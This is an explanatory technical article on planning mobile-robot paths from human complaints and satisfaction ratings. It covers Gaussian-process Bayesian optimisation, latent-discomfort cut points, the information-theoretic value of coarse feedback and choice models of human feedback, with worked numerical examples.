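# Planning robot paths from human complaints and satisfaction ratings

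## The planning problem and the tools it uses

Planning from human feedback is a branch of robotics in which a robot's route depends on the reactions of the people around it as well as on walls and furniture. For example, a delivery robot may have to cross a room to reach a storage cupboard. Someone writing at a desk wants it to stay away, while someone waiting for supplies wants it to pass within reach. Others may mind only when it rolls between them and a screen. The robot must reach the cupboard without hitting anything and should satisfy as many of these people as it can.

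*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) found that medical and post-partum units in one hospital received the same autonomous delivery robot very differently; the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions. In Tacoma, Washington, MultiCare Health System introduced delivery robots called Moxi in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. Nurses called the robots "annoying" and said they "got in the way", according to the Nurse.org article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, although administrators also objected on financial grounds.

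### Why designers cannot write the objective down

Most path planners minimise an objective, a formula that gives each candidate path a score. Length and energy use fit easily into such a formula, but comfort does not. Studies of distance show that the obvious approach, penalising paths that pass near people, does little to capture comfort.

People disagree about how close a robot should come. In *Close Encounters*, Walters, Dautenhahn, Koay and colleagues (2005) found that only a small majority of adults meeting a mechanical-looking robot individually for the first time preferred the distance people keep when talking to friends. The right distance also changes with the robot's posture. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had 41 seated people press a button to stop an approaching humanoid when it came as close as they found comfortable. They estimated that at 1.10 metres, 36% of people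 would stop the robot if it held its arms straight out, and 8% if its arms hung down. Part of this gap arises because the researchers measured from the robot's centre, and outstretched hands come closer to the person. Even so, a planner that uses the same comfort radius for both postures would be wrong for one of them.

Reacting at a greater distance is not always better. In a pilot study in a corridor with ten people, *Look Further* (2026) tested a robot that drove down the middle and moved aside at a set distance from the person. Participants found a reaction at 6 metres uncomfortably close, and some found one at 10 metres confusing.

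Adding more terms to the formula does not make it a good predictor of comfort. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, sent a robot past 32 volunteers in a hallway and asked them to rate their comfort from 1 to 5. They then built a predictor from six measures of motion, including speed, minimum distance and projected time to collision. It correctly classified 96 of 145 encounters (66%) as comfortable or uncomfortable, compared with 57% for minimum distance alone. The researchers tested both predictors on the same data they had used to build them. People reported comfort in 95 of the 145 encounters, so a rule that always answered "comfortable" would have been right only one time fewer than the six-measure predictor. The predictor does carry some information, because it makes different errors from that rule, but it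 is a poor substitute for asking people.

A complete formula would also need facts that the robot does not have. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues point out that preferences vary between users, tasks and environments, and that designers can hardly anticipate them without knowing where and how the robot will work. For example, a robot arm should carry a kitchen knife well away from bystanders and a glass of water well away from electronics.

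Luo, Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), at Duke University, therefore abandon the formula and plan from complaints alone in *Socially-Aware Robot Planning via Bandit Human Feedback*. *Human-in-the-Loop Robot Planning with Non-Contextual Bandit Feedback* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, adds people who rate how well the robot serves them. Both papers test their methods on simulated people.

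### Paths, planners and queries

A trajectory is the robot's planned path, written as a list of positions (waypoints) from start to goal. Luo and colleagues use 15 waypoints and Zhou and colleagues use 20. On a flat floor each waypoint has two coordinates, so planning a path with 20 waypoints means searching over 40 numbers.

The path must be obstacle-free, meaning that no straight segment between consecutive waypoints crosses an obstacle. It must also be drivable, or "dynamically feasible", meaning that some sequence of commands within the robot's limits would produce those positions. The simulated robots in both Duke papers roll forward and turn, so they cannot follow a path that requires sliding sideways, even in an empty room.

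A motion planner is a program that turns a rough request into a path that meets both conditions. The optimiser proposes the request, called the reference trajectory x, and the planner outputs the corrected trajectory m(x). Two different requests can lead to the same output, for instance when both cut through the same obstacle and the planner steers them around it. The robot drives m(x), and people judge that path too. Luo and colleagues argue that there is no point in asking for opinions on a path the robot cannot follow.

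The obstacles in these definitions are fixed objects. Luo and colleagues' planner has no record of where people are, so it accounts for collisions with them only through complaints. That is tolerable in simulation, but a real robot would need a separate system to avoid hitting people. Gao and colleagues also separate physical safety from comfort, treating safety as a hard limit and comfort as an additional goal.

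Both Duke papers use model predictive control as their motion planner. At each moment, the controller predicts the robot's motion a few steps ahead (five, in Luo and colleagues' simulations) and computes the commands that would keep it close to the reference trajectory with little control effort. It carries out the first command, then solves the problem again from the robot's new position. Replanning at every step lets it correct for earlier errors. Zhou and colleagues forbid contact with obstacles outright. Luo and colleagues instead use a penalty that grows steeply as the robot nears an obstacle. They report that the method performs badly when the goal is very close to an obstacle, because the penalty pushes the path away from the goal.

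A query means showing people one path and collecting their responses. The designer can treat those responses as a black-box function, whose value can be observed at chosen inputs but whose formula and slope are unknown. The input is a path, and the output is a complaint, silence or a rating. The responses are also bandit feedback, a term that comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a player learns what the chosen machine paid and nothing about the others. Similarly, the designer learns from a complaint that someone disliked the path the robot tried, but not why or how they would rate the alternatives.

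The search makes sense only if the function stays the same throughout. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that their simulated people's positions and tolerances change only at discrete moments and stay fixed in between. They also cap the number of queries, reasoning that nobody will give feedback hundreds of times for the same task.

### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

With so few answers available, it helps to predict how people would react to paths the robot has not yet tried. A Gaussian process is a probability model that can make these predictions. It models the unknown function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, with similar inputs having similar values. The model before any data is called the prior. Updating it with people's answers gives the posterior, which has a mean (the prediction) and a variance (the uncertainty) at every input.

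Suppose that the robot crosses a room in a straight line and can only choose among six lanes, numbered 0 to 5 and one metre apart. Each query returns a total dissatisfaction score for everyone present, so lower is better. Before asking anyone, the designer expects a score of 3 in every lane, with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between lanes x and x′, which expresses how strongly their scores should move together, is

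c(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2).

This gives 0.61 for neighbouring lanes, 0.14 for lanes two metres apart and 0.01 for lanes three metres apart. Zhou and colleagues use the same bell-shaped form for whole trajectories. It has two adjustable constants, one for the overall variance and one for how quickly similarity fades, both set to 1 here.

The robot now tries lane 1 and receives a score of 4, then lane 3 and receives a 2. The posterior follows from two formulas:

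mean(x) = 3 + c(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − 3)

variance(x) = 1 − c(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ c(x)

Here y holds the two scores, c(x) holds the covariances between lane x and the two lanes already tried, and C is the two-by-two matrix of covariances among the tried lanes, with ones on the diagonal and 0.135 elsewhere. The product C⁻¹(y − 3) is (1.157, −1.157). For lane 4, the vector c(x) is (0.011, 0.607), so the mean is 3 + 0.011 × 1.157 − 0.607 × 1.157, or 2.31. The variance is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.79. Lane 3 went well, so lane 4 next to it will probably go well too, but this prediction is quite uncertain.

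| Lane | Mean | Standard deviation (SD) | Mean − 1 × SD | Mean − 3 × SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.69 | 0.79 | 2.90 | 1.31 |
| 1 (tried) | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.59 | 2.41 | 1.22 |
| 3 (tried) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.52 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 0.99 | 1.85 | −0.13 |

Bayesian optimisation uses such predictions to choose the next query. Zhou and colleagues pick the input with the lowest value of the mean minus κ times the standard deviation, where the designer sets κ. With κ at 0, the rule would keep sending the robot back to lane 3. With κ at 1, it selects lane 4, which is promising and untried. With κ at 3, uncertainty dominates and the rule selects lane 5, about which the model has almost no information. After each query, the program adds the answer to the data, recomputes the posterior and chooses again, until the query budget runs out.

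The example simplifies in two ways. First, its standard deviation of zero at the tried lanes assumes that people would give exactly the same answer if asked again. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) instead add a noise term to the model, so that some uncertainty remains even where data exist. Second, the last column contains negative entries, which are impossible as scores. An ordinary Gaussian process sets no lower limit on its predictions, but complaints and ratings have both a lower and an upper limit.

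The method dates back at least to 1964 and reached robot hardware in 2007, when researchers used it to tune a robot's gait. According to Stenger and colleagues, it suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or other resources and gives a noisy result. Asking people for their opinions largely fits that description. Stenger and colleagues count the κ rule, which they write with β, among the simplest available and recommend alternatives that don't depend on such a setting. Their typical application has fewer than ten numbers to tune, whereas a trajectory has 40, so Zhou and colleagues have to compress it before the search becomes practical.

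### Moving obstacles, demonstrations and comparisons

The more common approach to planning among people treats them as moving obstacles. Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a current example, *SoGuDiff*, which uses each pedestrian's position and velocity to extrapolate their motion, keeps a clearance around it and replans as the robot moves. Most such systems, by their account, commit to one fixed social behaviour, but *SoGuDiff* lets an operator adjust how closely the robot passes, on which side, how readily it yields and how far it defers to groups. Someone still has to choose those settings. Collision avoidance alone also cannot represent the person waiting for supplies, because it treats people only as obstacles to steer around.

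The Duke formulation is general enough to represent that person, but that generality means it needs more queries. A camera could often show where people are standing, and a planner that works from bandit feedback alone has to use queries to learn what that information would have suggested.

Other researchers have people teach the robot. In learning from demonstration, a person shows the robot a good path and the robot imitates it. Jain and colleagues note that good paths are hard to demonstrate with a many-jointed arm, because the person has to specify the whole arm's configuration at every moment. Their system lets the user make a smaller correction instead, either by moving a single waypoint by hand or by looking down a ranked list and clicking on the first trajectory that is better than the top one. Unlike a complaint, even a small correction shows the robot a direction in which to improve,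 but the system requires complete knowledge of the objects in the scene.

Pairwise comparison asks even less of a person, who sees two trajectories and picks one. Luo and colleagues object that methods built on such comparisons assume stable preferences and typically need far more data than people will supply. The objection is plausible for a room in which people keep changing places, but their experiments include no comparison-based method, so it rests on the general reputation of such methods. Ratings and comparisons are also more alike than the objection suggests. If the same person gives two paths different ratings, that amounts to a comparison, but matching ratings don't rank the paths, and matches are hard to avoid when the only possible answers are "complaint" and "no complaint".

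## Writing complaints and ratings as functions of a path

Zhou and colleagues divide the people in a room into two groups according to how they answer. Each complainer has a function that takes a path and returns 1 for a complaint or 0 for no discomfort. Each rater has a function that takes a path and returns a whole number from 0 to k for how well the robot served them, where lower numbers mean greater satisfaction. If P is the path the robot actually drives, then

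complaint: f(P) is 0 or 1

rating: g(P) is 0, 1, 2, ... or k.

The definitions require nothing more. Everyone has their own function, which may depend on any feature of the path. A simulation needs formulas to generate the answers, and Zhou and colleagues base both on distance. A complainer stands at a hidden position a and objects if the path enters a disc of hidden radius R around it. A rater stands at a hidden position b and wants the robot close:

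f(P) = 1 if dist(P, a) ≤ R, and 0 otherwise

g(P) = min(floor(dist(P, b) / r), k)

Here dist is the shortest distance from the person to any point on the path, floor rounds down to a whole number, and r is the extra distance that worsens the rating by one. Zhou and colleagues set k to 5. With r = 2, a rater gives 0 to a path less than 2 units away and 1 to a path between 2 and 4 units away. At 10 units or more, the rating stays at 5.

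The paper's labels change partway through. The definitions use c for the people who complain and f for the people who rate, but the experiment section uses f for those who complain and c for those who rate. Both versions of the paper contain this swap. The experiment has 5 people in group c and 20 in group f. Because these counts appear in the experiment section, they most likely mean 20 complainers and 5 raters, not the 5 complainers and 20 raters that the definitions would imply. The first version by Zhou and colleagues also prints a comma in the rating formula where the division sign should be.

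### Three people and three paths

Suppose a robot crosses an empty floor from (0, 0) to (20, 20) and can turn sharp corners. Person A at (8, 10) and person C at (14, 9) each complain if the robot comes within 2 units of them. Person B at (14, 6) is waiting for supplies and rates with r = 2 and k = 5. Path 1 is the straight diagonal. Path 2 goes straight to (12, 6) and then straight to (20, 20). Path 3 does the same via (4, 14).

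The distance from a person to a straight segment is the perpendicular distance, or the distance to the nearer end if the perpendicular misses the segment. A is |8 − 10| / √2 = 1.41 units from the diagonal, so A complains about Path 1. B is |14 − 6| / √2 = 5.66 units away. Dividing by 2 gives 2.83, which rounds down to a rating of 2.

| Path | Distance to A | A's answer | Distance to C | C's answer | Distance to B | B's rating |
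|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (diagonal) | 1.41 | complaint | 3.54 | none | 5.66 | 2 |
| 2 (via (12, 6)) | 5.37 | none | 0.25 | complaint | 1.74 | 0 |
| 3 (via (4, 14)) | 4.94 | none | 8.19 | none | 11.00 | 5 |

Path 2 passes very close to C, although its nearest waypoint is 3.61 units away. A simulation that checked only waypoints would miss C's complaint. Luo and colleagues avoid this by having a simulated person complain if any segment of the path crosses their zone.

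None of the three paths satisfies everyone, but a route via (16, 5) does, even though B and C want opposite things and stand only 3 units apart. It passes 1.55 units from B, who gives it a 0, and stays 2.96 units from C and more than 7 from A, so neither C nor A complains.

### One hidden quantity with one or several cut points

Complaints and ratings can both be treated as coarse reports of latent discomfort, a continuous quantity that nobody observes. B's discomfort grows with distance from the path, so it can equal that distance. A's grows as the robot gets closer, so it can equal minus the distance. A cut point is a value of latent discomfort at which the reported answer changes. B has five cut points, at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and B's rating is how many of them B's discomfort has reached. On Path 1, B's discomfort is 5.66, which has reached the cut points at 2 and 4, so the rating is 2.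 A has one cut point, at −2, so a complaint can be treated as a rating with k = 1.

Both functions are flat between cut points. Suppose the robot bends Path 1 slightly, to pass through (10.3, 9.7) instead of (10, 10). A's distance rises from 1.41 to 1.80, B's falls from 5.66 to 5.23 and C's falls from 3.54 to 3.17. A and B are better off, but all three answers stay the same, so the robot cannot detect the improvement. If it bends the path a little further, through (10.5, 9.5), A's distance reaches 2.05 and the complaint disappears. The slope of each function is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

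The simulated cut points are exact, and a rater's are evenly spaced. Real ones need not be either, though a probability model can allow for some imprecision. It is also hard to say where a real person's cut point for complaining lies. Jafari and colleagues chose to count any rating below 4 out of 5 as uncomfortable, but a pedestrian who circles 3 on a questionnaire may not have been bothered enough to complain.

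In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) had 32 people walk down a corridor past a humanoid robot at nine distances, from 50 to 130 centimetres, and rate their comfort from 1 to 7. Average comfort was 4.12 at 50 centimetres, rose smoothly with distance and levelled off at around 90 centimetres. To recommend a distance from this curve, they too had to decide how much comfort was enough. A comfort level of 6, which they call arbitrary, corresponds to 80 centimetres between the centres of the person and the robot. A level of 5 would correspond to about 60 centimetres.

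The smooth average is compatible with individual ratings that jump at cut points. Each participant had to choose whole numbers, and if people switch from one number to the next at different distances, their average will still look smooth.

### Answer format and wish are separate

In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, everyone who complains wants the robot to stay away and everyone who rates wants it to come close. The definitions also allow the reverse. Someone waiting for a delivery could complain that the robot never came near, and someone trying to concentrate could rate how intrusive it was from 0 to 5. Because the simulation includes neither case, its results cannot separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of what people want.

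*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between the purpose of an answer and the number of possible answers, which are two of the nine dimensions it uses to classify feedback. Complaints and ratings have the same purpose, to evaluate what the robot did, but differ in how many answers a person can choose from. Neither dimension records whether the person wants the robot nearer or farther away.

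The answers may not settle that either. B gives Paths 1, 2 and 3 ratings of 2, 0 and 5. A person at (4, 14) who wants the robot to keep away, and whose rating is 5 − min(floor(distance / 2), 5), would give the same ratings, because the three paths pass 7.07, 10.73 and 0 units from them. After three queries, the planner therefore cannot distinguish someone in the lower right who wants the robot close from someone in the upper left who wants it far away. A fourth path through the corner (20, 0) would separate them, because B would rate it 3 and the other person would rate it 0. A black-box method can improve the ratings without identifying which explanation is true, but it then cannot use the explanation to predict reactions to very different paths.

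### People who move and change their tolerance

Luo and colleagues use only complaints, but they let the complaint function change over time, so they label it by both person and moment. At each new moment in their simulation, every person jumps to a random point within 0.3, 0.5 or 1 unit of their previous position, depending on the experiment. Each person's disc also gets a new radius, drawn at random from 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The changing radius represents how people may become more or less tolerant depending on the work they are doing.

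An answer therefore depends on both the path and when the person gives it. If A finishes a delicate task and their radius shrinks from 2 to 1, A no longer complains about Path 1, because it passes 1.41 units away. The planner's record of the earlier complaint is now misleading, even though A has been consistent.

The random draws are a crude model of changing tolerance. Simulated people have no lasting temperament, so the most tolerant person can become the least tolerant in one step, and the changes do not depend on what the robot did before. Evidence is mixed on whether real people's comfort depends on the robot's earlier behaviour. Jafari and colleagues found no significant trend in comfort over five consecutive encounters with a robot moving at the same speed. Neggers and colleagues, however, found that average comfort over the same set of distances was 6.19 when the robot passed farther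 away on each successive trial and 5.64 when it passed closer. In their fitted curves, a comfort level of 6 corresponds to about 69 centimetres in the first case and 90 in the second.

The researchers suspect that participants compared each pass with the one before. But everyone experienced the increasing distances first, so boredom or fatigue could also have lowered the later ratings. If participants did compare passes, a planner that tests paths one after another will get responses that depend partly on the order of the tests, an effect neither Duke model accounts for.

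### What a disc leaves out

Both simulations make discomfort depend only on how close the path comes, though speed matters too. The waypoints in both Duke papers are separated by fixed time intervals, so a wider gap between them means a faster robot. A complaint function could use these gaps to account for speed.

In Jafari and colleagues' hallway, average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 when the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second and 3.56 when it moved at 2.8. Comfort was slightly more closely related to projected time to collision than to minimum distance, although both relationships were modest. Neggers and colleagues ran a second experiment in which an industrial robot passed 21 people at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. Comfort generally fell as speed rose, but at larger distances people preferred 0.8 metres per second to the slowest speed, perhaps because they had to wait for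 the slow robot to finish.

Behaviour in public spaces also suggests that the radius should vary. Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, found that people in recordings of pedestrian zones left a moving robot about 0.23 metres more room than they left other pedestrians when the space was less crowded, but only about 0.05 metres more when it was more crowded. The clearance grew roughly in proportion to the robot's speed. These distances may differ from what people wanted, since someone in a dense crowd may have no room to step away from a robot that bothers them.

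A disc also extends equally far in all directions. In Neggers and colleagues' second experiment, people were less comfortable when the robot overtook them from behind than when it passed them head-on at the same speed and distance. The researchers think this is because people can see where an oncoming robot is going but have to rely on hearing when it is behind them. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Humans and robots need to learn to understand each other*, an article about Neggers's doctoral research, reports that a robot becomes less predictable when it begins to move out of sight. A more realistic complaint zone might therefore extend farther behind a person than in front.

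Some complaints have little to do with the robot's distance from the person. Luo and colleagues define discomfort to include a robot blocking someone's view or interfering with their task, although their simulation uses only discs. Suppose C is watching a screen at (14, 15). Path 1 crosses C's line of sight at (14, 14), so C might well complain, even though the robot stays 3.54 units away and the disc model predicts no complaint.

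Speed, direction and line of sight require a more complicated formula, but the answer can still be a function of the path. Other influences, such as the robot's posture, are harder to account for because the path does not contain them. Gao and colleagues found that posture affects how close people let the robot come, so people could give different answers to two identical lists of waypoints. A planner would have to hold the posture fixed or include it in the input.

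The same experiment also gives reason to doubt that a yes-or-no answer and a rating measure the same latent discomfort. After pressing the button to stop the robot, participants answered five questions that the researchers combined into a comfort score. If the button and the score measured the same thing, the scores should have been about equal across postures, because participants stopped the robot at their own limit each time. In the smaller room, however, the average score was 4.1 out of 7 with the arms down and 3.0 with the arms fully extended. Comfort scores were also lower in a space 2.5 metres wide than in one 5 metres wide, but the researchers detected no difference in stopping distance.

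The comparison is imperfect, because the questions covered the whole approach and asked about matters such as intimidation and predictability. Still, it would be risky to assume that a complaint is just a rating with fewer possible answers, since people may press a button for one reason and give a low score for another.

### What silence can mean

Zhou and colleagues define a 0 from a complainer as "no discomfort". In a real room, the robot would often have to infer that 0 from the absence of a complaint. A person who didn't complain may have been content, but they may also have been looking the other way, left the room, or found the robot irritating but not thought it worth reporting. Luo and colleagues note that people may be unable to see the robot's whole path.

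Treating a person who didn't notice the robot as one who wasn't bothered by it can reverse the ranking of two paths. If A is facing away when the robot drives Path 1 and does not notice it, the path receives no complaints and a rating of 2 from B. Path 3 also receives no complaints, but B rates it 5. Path 1 now looks better because it ties on complaints and has the better rating, although it would bother A as soon as they turned around.

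How to read silence depends on whether the robot asked for an answer. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback that a system requests. They note that when people are free to comment but don't, a system can read their silence as agreement. It should then also consider how often each person comments, because someone who rarely does so may speak up only when they feel strongly. Asking everyone to press either "complaint" or "no complaint" would remove some of the ambiguity, but it would interrupt people who had nothing to say. People who had not seen the robot would also need an "I didn't notice" option.

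With cameras or other sensors, a system could estimate who could have seen the robot. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues count a pedestrian as interacting with a robot only if the robot is within a certain angle of the pedestrian's walking direction and the two are on course to come within 0.8 metres of each other in the next 3 seconds. A planner could use a similar rule to record a missing answer instead of a 0 for people who probably did not see the robot. But the rule requires each person's position and heading, which the Duke planners do not have.

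Missing ratings need the same care because 0 is the best possible rating on Zhou and colleagues' scale. A program that filled in blanks with zeros would count everyone who didn't answer as completely satisfied.

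## How much a complaint or a rating tells the robot

An answer is useful to a planner only if the planner could not have predicted it. If the robot never comes near someone who wants it to stay away, their silence adds nothing to what the planner already believed. Information theory measures this unpredictability as entropy. If the possible answers to a query have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the answer is

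H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

and its unit is the bit. A yes-or-no answer has the most entropy, 1 bit, when a complaint and no complaint are equally likely. A rating from 0 to 5 has the most, log₂ 6 or about 2.58 bits, when all six values are equally likely.

Entropy describes the answer, but the planner wants to learn about the people. Let θ stand for whatever it does not know about them, such as where they are and how much they tolerate. The expected information gain of a query is the average amount by which the answer reduces the entropy of θ. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, use an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

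expected information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer if θ were known)

The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even with complete knowledge of the person. It measures how inconsistently the person answers. If the person answers without error, this term is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the answer.

### The yield depends on the path

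Suppose a person is equally likely to be in any of 20 places in a room. If a path would bother them in 10 of those places, the probability of a complaint is 0.5. Either a complaint or silence would rule out half the places, so the robot gains 1 bit. If a path would bother them in only two places, the probability of a complaint is 0.1. A complaint would leave two possible places, and the robot would gain 3.32 bits. Silence is nine times as likely, but it would leave 18 possible places, and the robot would gain only 0.15 bits. On average, the robot gains 0.47 bits from the second path.

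The information in a rating also depends on what the planner already expects. Person B's rating worsens by one every 2 units and stays at 5 from 10 units onwards. If the planner considers every distance from 0 to 20 units equally likely, a rating of 5 has probability 0.5 and each of the other five ratings has probability 0.1, so the rating provides 2.16 bits. If the planner already knows that the path will pass more than 10 units from B, the rating is certain to be 5 and provides no information. If the planner is 90% sure of a 5 and considers the other five ratings equally likely, the rating provides 0.70 bits, which is less than a complaint with even odds provides.

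A planner designed only to gain information would therefore keep choosing paths with an even chance of bothering people. People rarely want those paths, so a search has to balance learning with serving people well, as the κ rule does.

### Inconsistent answers

If a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and a complaint is as likely as not, their answer yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If they press at random, the answer still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the information gain is zero. An unpredictable answer is informative only when the planner's uncertainty about the person, rather than random pressing, makes it hard to predict.

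Reliability can also depend on the query. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that a person's choice between two items is unreliable when the items are nearly identical or have little in common. Complaints are probably unreliable in a similar way when a path is right at the edge of someone's tolerance, where the answer may be nearly random however well the planner knows that person. The best query is one whose answer the planner cannot predict but the person is sure of.

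### What the cut points discard

Statisticians have worked out how much information is lost when people report latent discomfort so coarsely. Suppose a path causes a person a true discomfort u, but on any one run they feel u plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ. They complain if the feeling reaches their cut point t.

Fisher information measures how precisely repeated answers can determine u. If each of n independent answers has Fisher information I, no unbiased estimate of u can have a variance below 1/(nI). An instrument that read the person's feeling exactly would provide 1/σ² per reading. For a yes-or-no answer, the Fisher information is the square of the rate at which the complaint probability p changes with u, divided by p(1 − p). Let z = (u − t)/σ, the distance from the cut point in standard deviations. Then p = Φ(z), the standard normal probability of a value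 below z, and p changes at the rate φ(z)/σ, where φ is the normal density. Therefore

I = φ(z)² / (σ² Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))).

When the true discomfort is exactly at the cut point, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and the product of the two probabilities is 1/4, so I = 2/(πσ²). The complaint keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in an exact reading, so about 157 answers give as much information as 100 readings. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no other way of turning such a reading into a yes or no keeps more of the information.

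A badly placed cut point preserves much less of the information. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) notes that the fraction preserved falls below 15% when the cut point is two or more standard deviations from the mean. The formula gives 44% at one standard deviation and 13% at two. At two, the person nearly always gives the same answer, so a small change in discomfort rarely changes the answer.

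Extra cut points recover most of the lost information. In *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013) searched for the best positions and computed how much Fisher information remained. Their figures correspond to 64% for two possible answers, 88% for four and 97% for eight. They also point out that adding a cut point never reduces the information.

However, a designer cannot put people's cut points in the best positions. The following table shows the results of the same calculation for a rating with five cut points, spaced one standard deviation apart, and for a complaint with a single cut point, at the same position as the rating's middle one.

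| Distance of true discomfort from the middle cut point | Complaint keeps | Six-level rating keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 92% |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 90% |
| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 78% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | 46% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.06% | 13% |

At the middle cut point, the rating provides less than one and a half times as much information as the complaint. Three standard deviations away, it provides about 30 times as much, so most of the rating's advantage comes from its wider range rather than its finer detail. In the last row, discomfort is two standard deviations past the outermost cut point. The rating keeps 13% there, the same as a complaint at that distance from its own cut point, because the other four cut points are too far away to help.

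Kipnis and Duchi show that adjusting the threshold based on earlier answers solves the placement problem. With enough answers, a single adjustment achieves the full 64% wherever the true value lies, which no scheme with thresholds fixed in advance can do. A robot cannot adjust a person's threshold for complaining, but it can drive nearer or farther away until complaints are about as likely as silence. Changing the distance also changes the discomfort, so the planner can combine the answers only with at least a rough estimate of how discomfort varies with distance.

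These percentages also depend on the shape of the noise. Cabral Farias and Brossier's results imply that a single well-placed cut point keeps 81% of the information under Cauchy noise, which produces more extreme values, and all of it under Laplace noise, which has a sharp central peak. Nobody knows which shape fits people's reactions to robots, so 64% is only a guide. The calculation also assumes that answers are independent, but someone who sees the same path twice may repeat their earlier answer.

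### Adding the answers together

Zhou and colleagues' search receives one number per path, the count of complaints plus a weight λ times the sum of the ratings, along with penalties that the program computes itself. It does not use the individual answers.

With 20 complainers and 5 six-level raters, the separate answers can provide up to 20 × 1 + 5 × 2.58 = 32.9 bits. If λ is 1, the total is a whole number from 0 to 45. It has 46 possible values and can provide at most log₂ 46, or 5.5 bits. Even that overstates what remains, because middling totals are much more common than extreme ones. If all the answers are independent and every possible answer is equally likely, which is what it takes to reach 32.9 bits, the total has an entropy of only about 4.2 bits. (With 5 complainers and 20 raters, the other reading of the paper's labels, the limits would be 56.7 bits for separate answers and 6.7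 for the total.)

A total of 5 could mean five complaints and perfect ratings, or no complaints and one rater whom the robot never came near. There are 65,005 different sets of answers that add up to 5. If the robot changes its path in a way that satisfies one complainer but upsets another, the planner receives the same total as before.

Keeping two totals, one for complaints and one for ratings, raises the limit to log₂(21 × 26), or 9.1 bits. A single weighted total can hold the same information if the weight λ is suitable. With λ = 1/26, for example, the whole part is the number of complaints and the fractional part gives the ratings total. But designers choose λ to balance the interests of the two groups, and a weight this small would make the ratings almost irrelevant.

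The loss matters less if the planner only has to identify which of the paths it has already tried had the lowest total. It matters more when the planner has to predict reactions to new paths, because separate answers can help locate people. Real gains would also be smaller than 32.9 bits, because people standing together tend to react alike and complaints are often unlikely. If each of the 20 complainers has a 10% chance of complaining, their separate answers provide at most 9.4 bits rather than 20.

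### Choosing which kind of answer to request

A robot that can ask for several kinds of feedback needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind as a choice. The person has a set of options, which the robot may have to infer, and each option corresponds to a trajectory or a range of trajectories. The person also has a reward function r that scores trajectories, with higher scores for better ones. When each option c corresponds to one trajectory, the model is

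P(person chooses c) = exp(β r(c)) / sum of exp(β r) over all the options.

The number β, called rationality, describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become more likely to choose the option they prefer most.

Some kinds of feedback fit this form easily. In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to let it continue or make it stay where it is. A complaint is most like punishment, where the person chooses between rewarding and punishing the robot. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so they interpret punishment as a preference for the expected trajectory over the actual one. If the expected path scores 1 point higher, the probability of punishment is 73% with β = 1 and 95% with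 β = 3. On this account, a path that would upset someone on the robot's first day might draw no complaint after a week of worse ones, because the person would expect less.

Graded ratings fit less well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the options are all the scores a person could give, and every score corresponds to the same displayed trajectory. On its own, the formula would therefore make every score equally likely, and the robot would learn nothing from a rating. Using ratings requires a further assumption about which scores go with which rewards, such as a set of cut points.

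Once each kind of feedback has a probability model, the robot can calculate how much information it expects to gain from each kind and request the one with the most. Jeon and colleagues tested a simplified version with demonstrations and comparisons. Their simulated robot moved through grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, where the reward depended on the colours along its path. It asked 10 questions about four grids, and the researchers then tested it on four others. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations worked best at first and comparisons later. Using both led to smaller errors than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

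The simulated people in this experiment never made mistakes. Each answer ruled out every reward function inconsistent with it, and the robot chose the kind of question likely to leave the fewest. The result supports mixing kinds of feedback, but it does not show which kind is best when people are unreliable.

### How reliability changes the choice

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared how much information a robot gets from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. The tests used grids of 10 by 10 cells in four colours and 1,000 candidate reward functions. Demonstrations provided the most information when the simulated people were highly reliable. When reliability (β) was equally low for both, comparisons provided more than demonstrations. A person giving a demonstration can choose among many actions, and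 an unreliable person will often choose one that reveals little. A comparison offers only two options, and the robot can select two that differ in an informative way. Starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons is therefore not always the best order.

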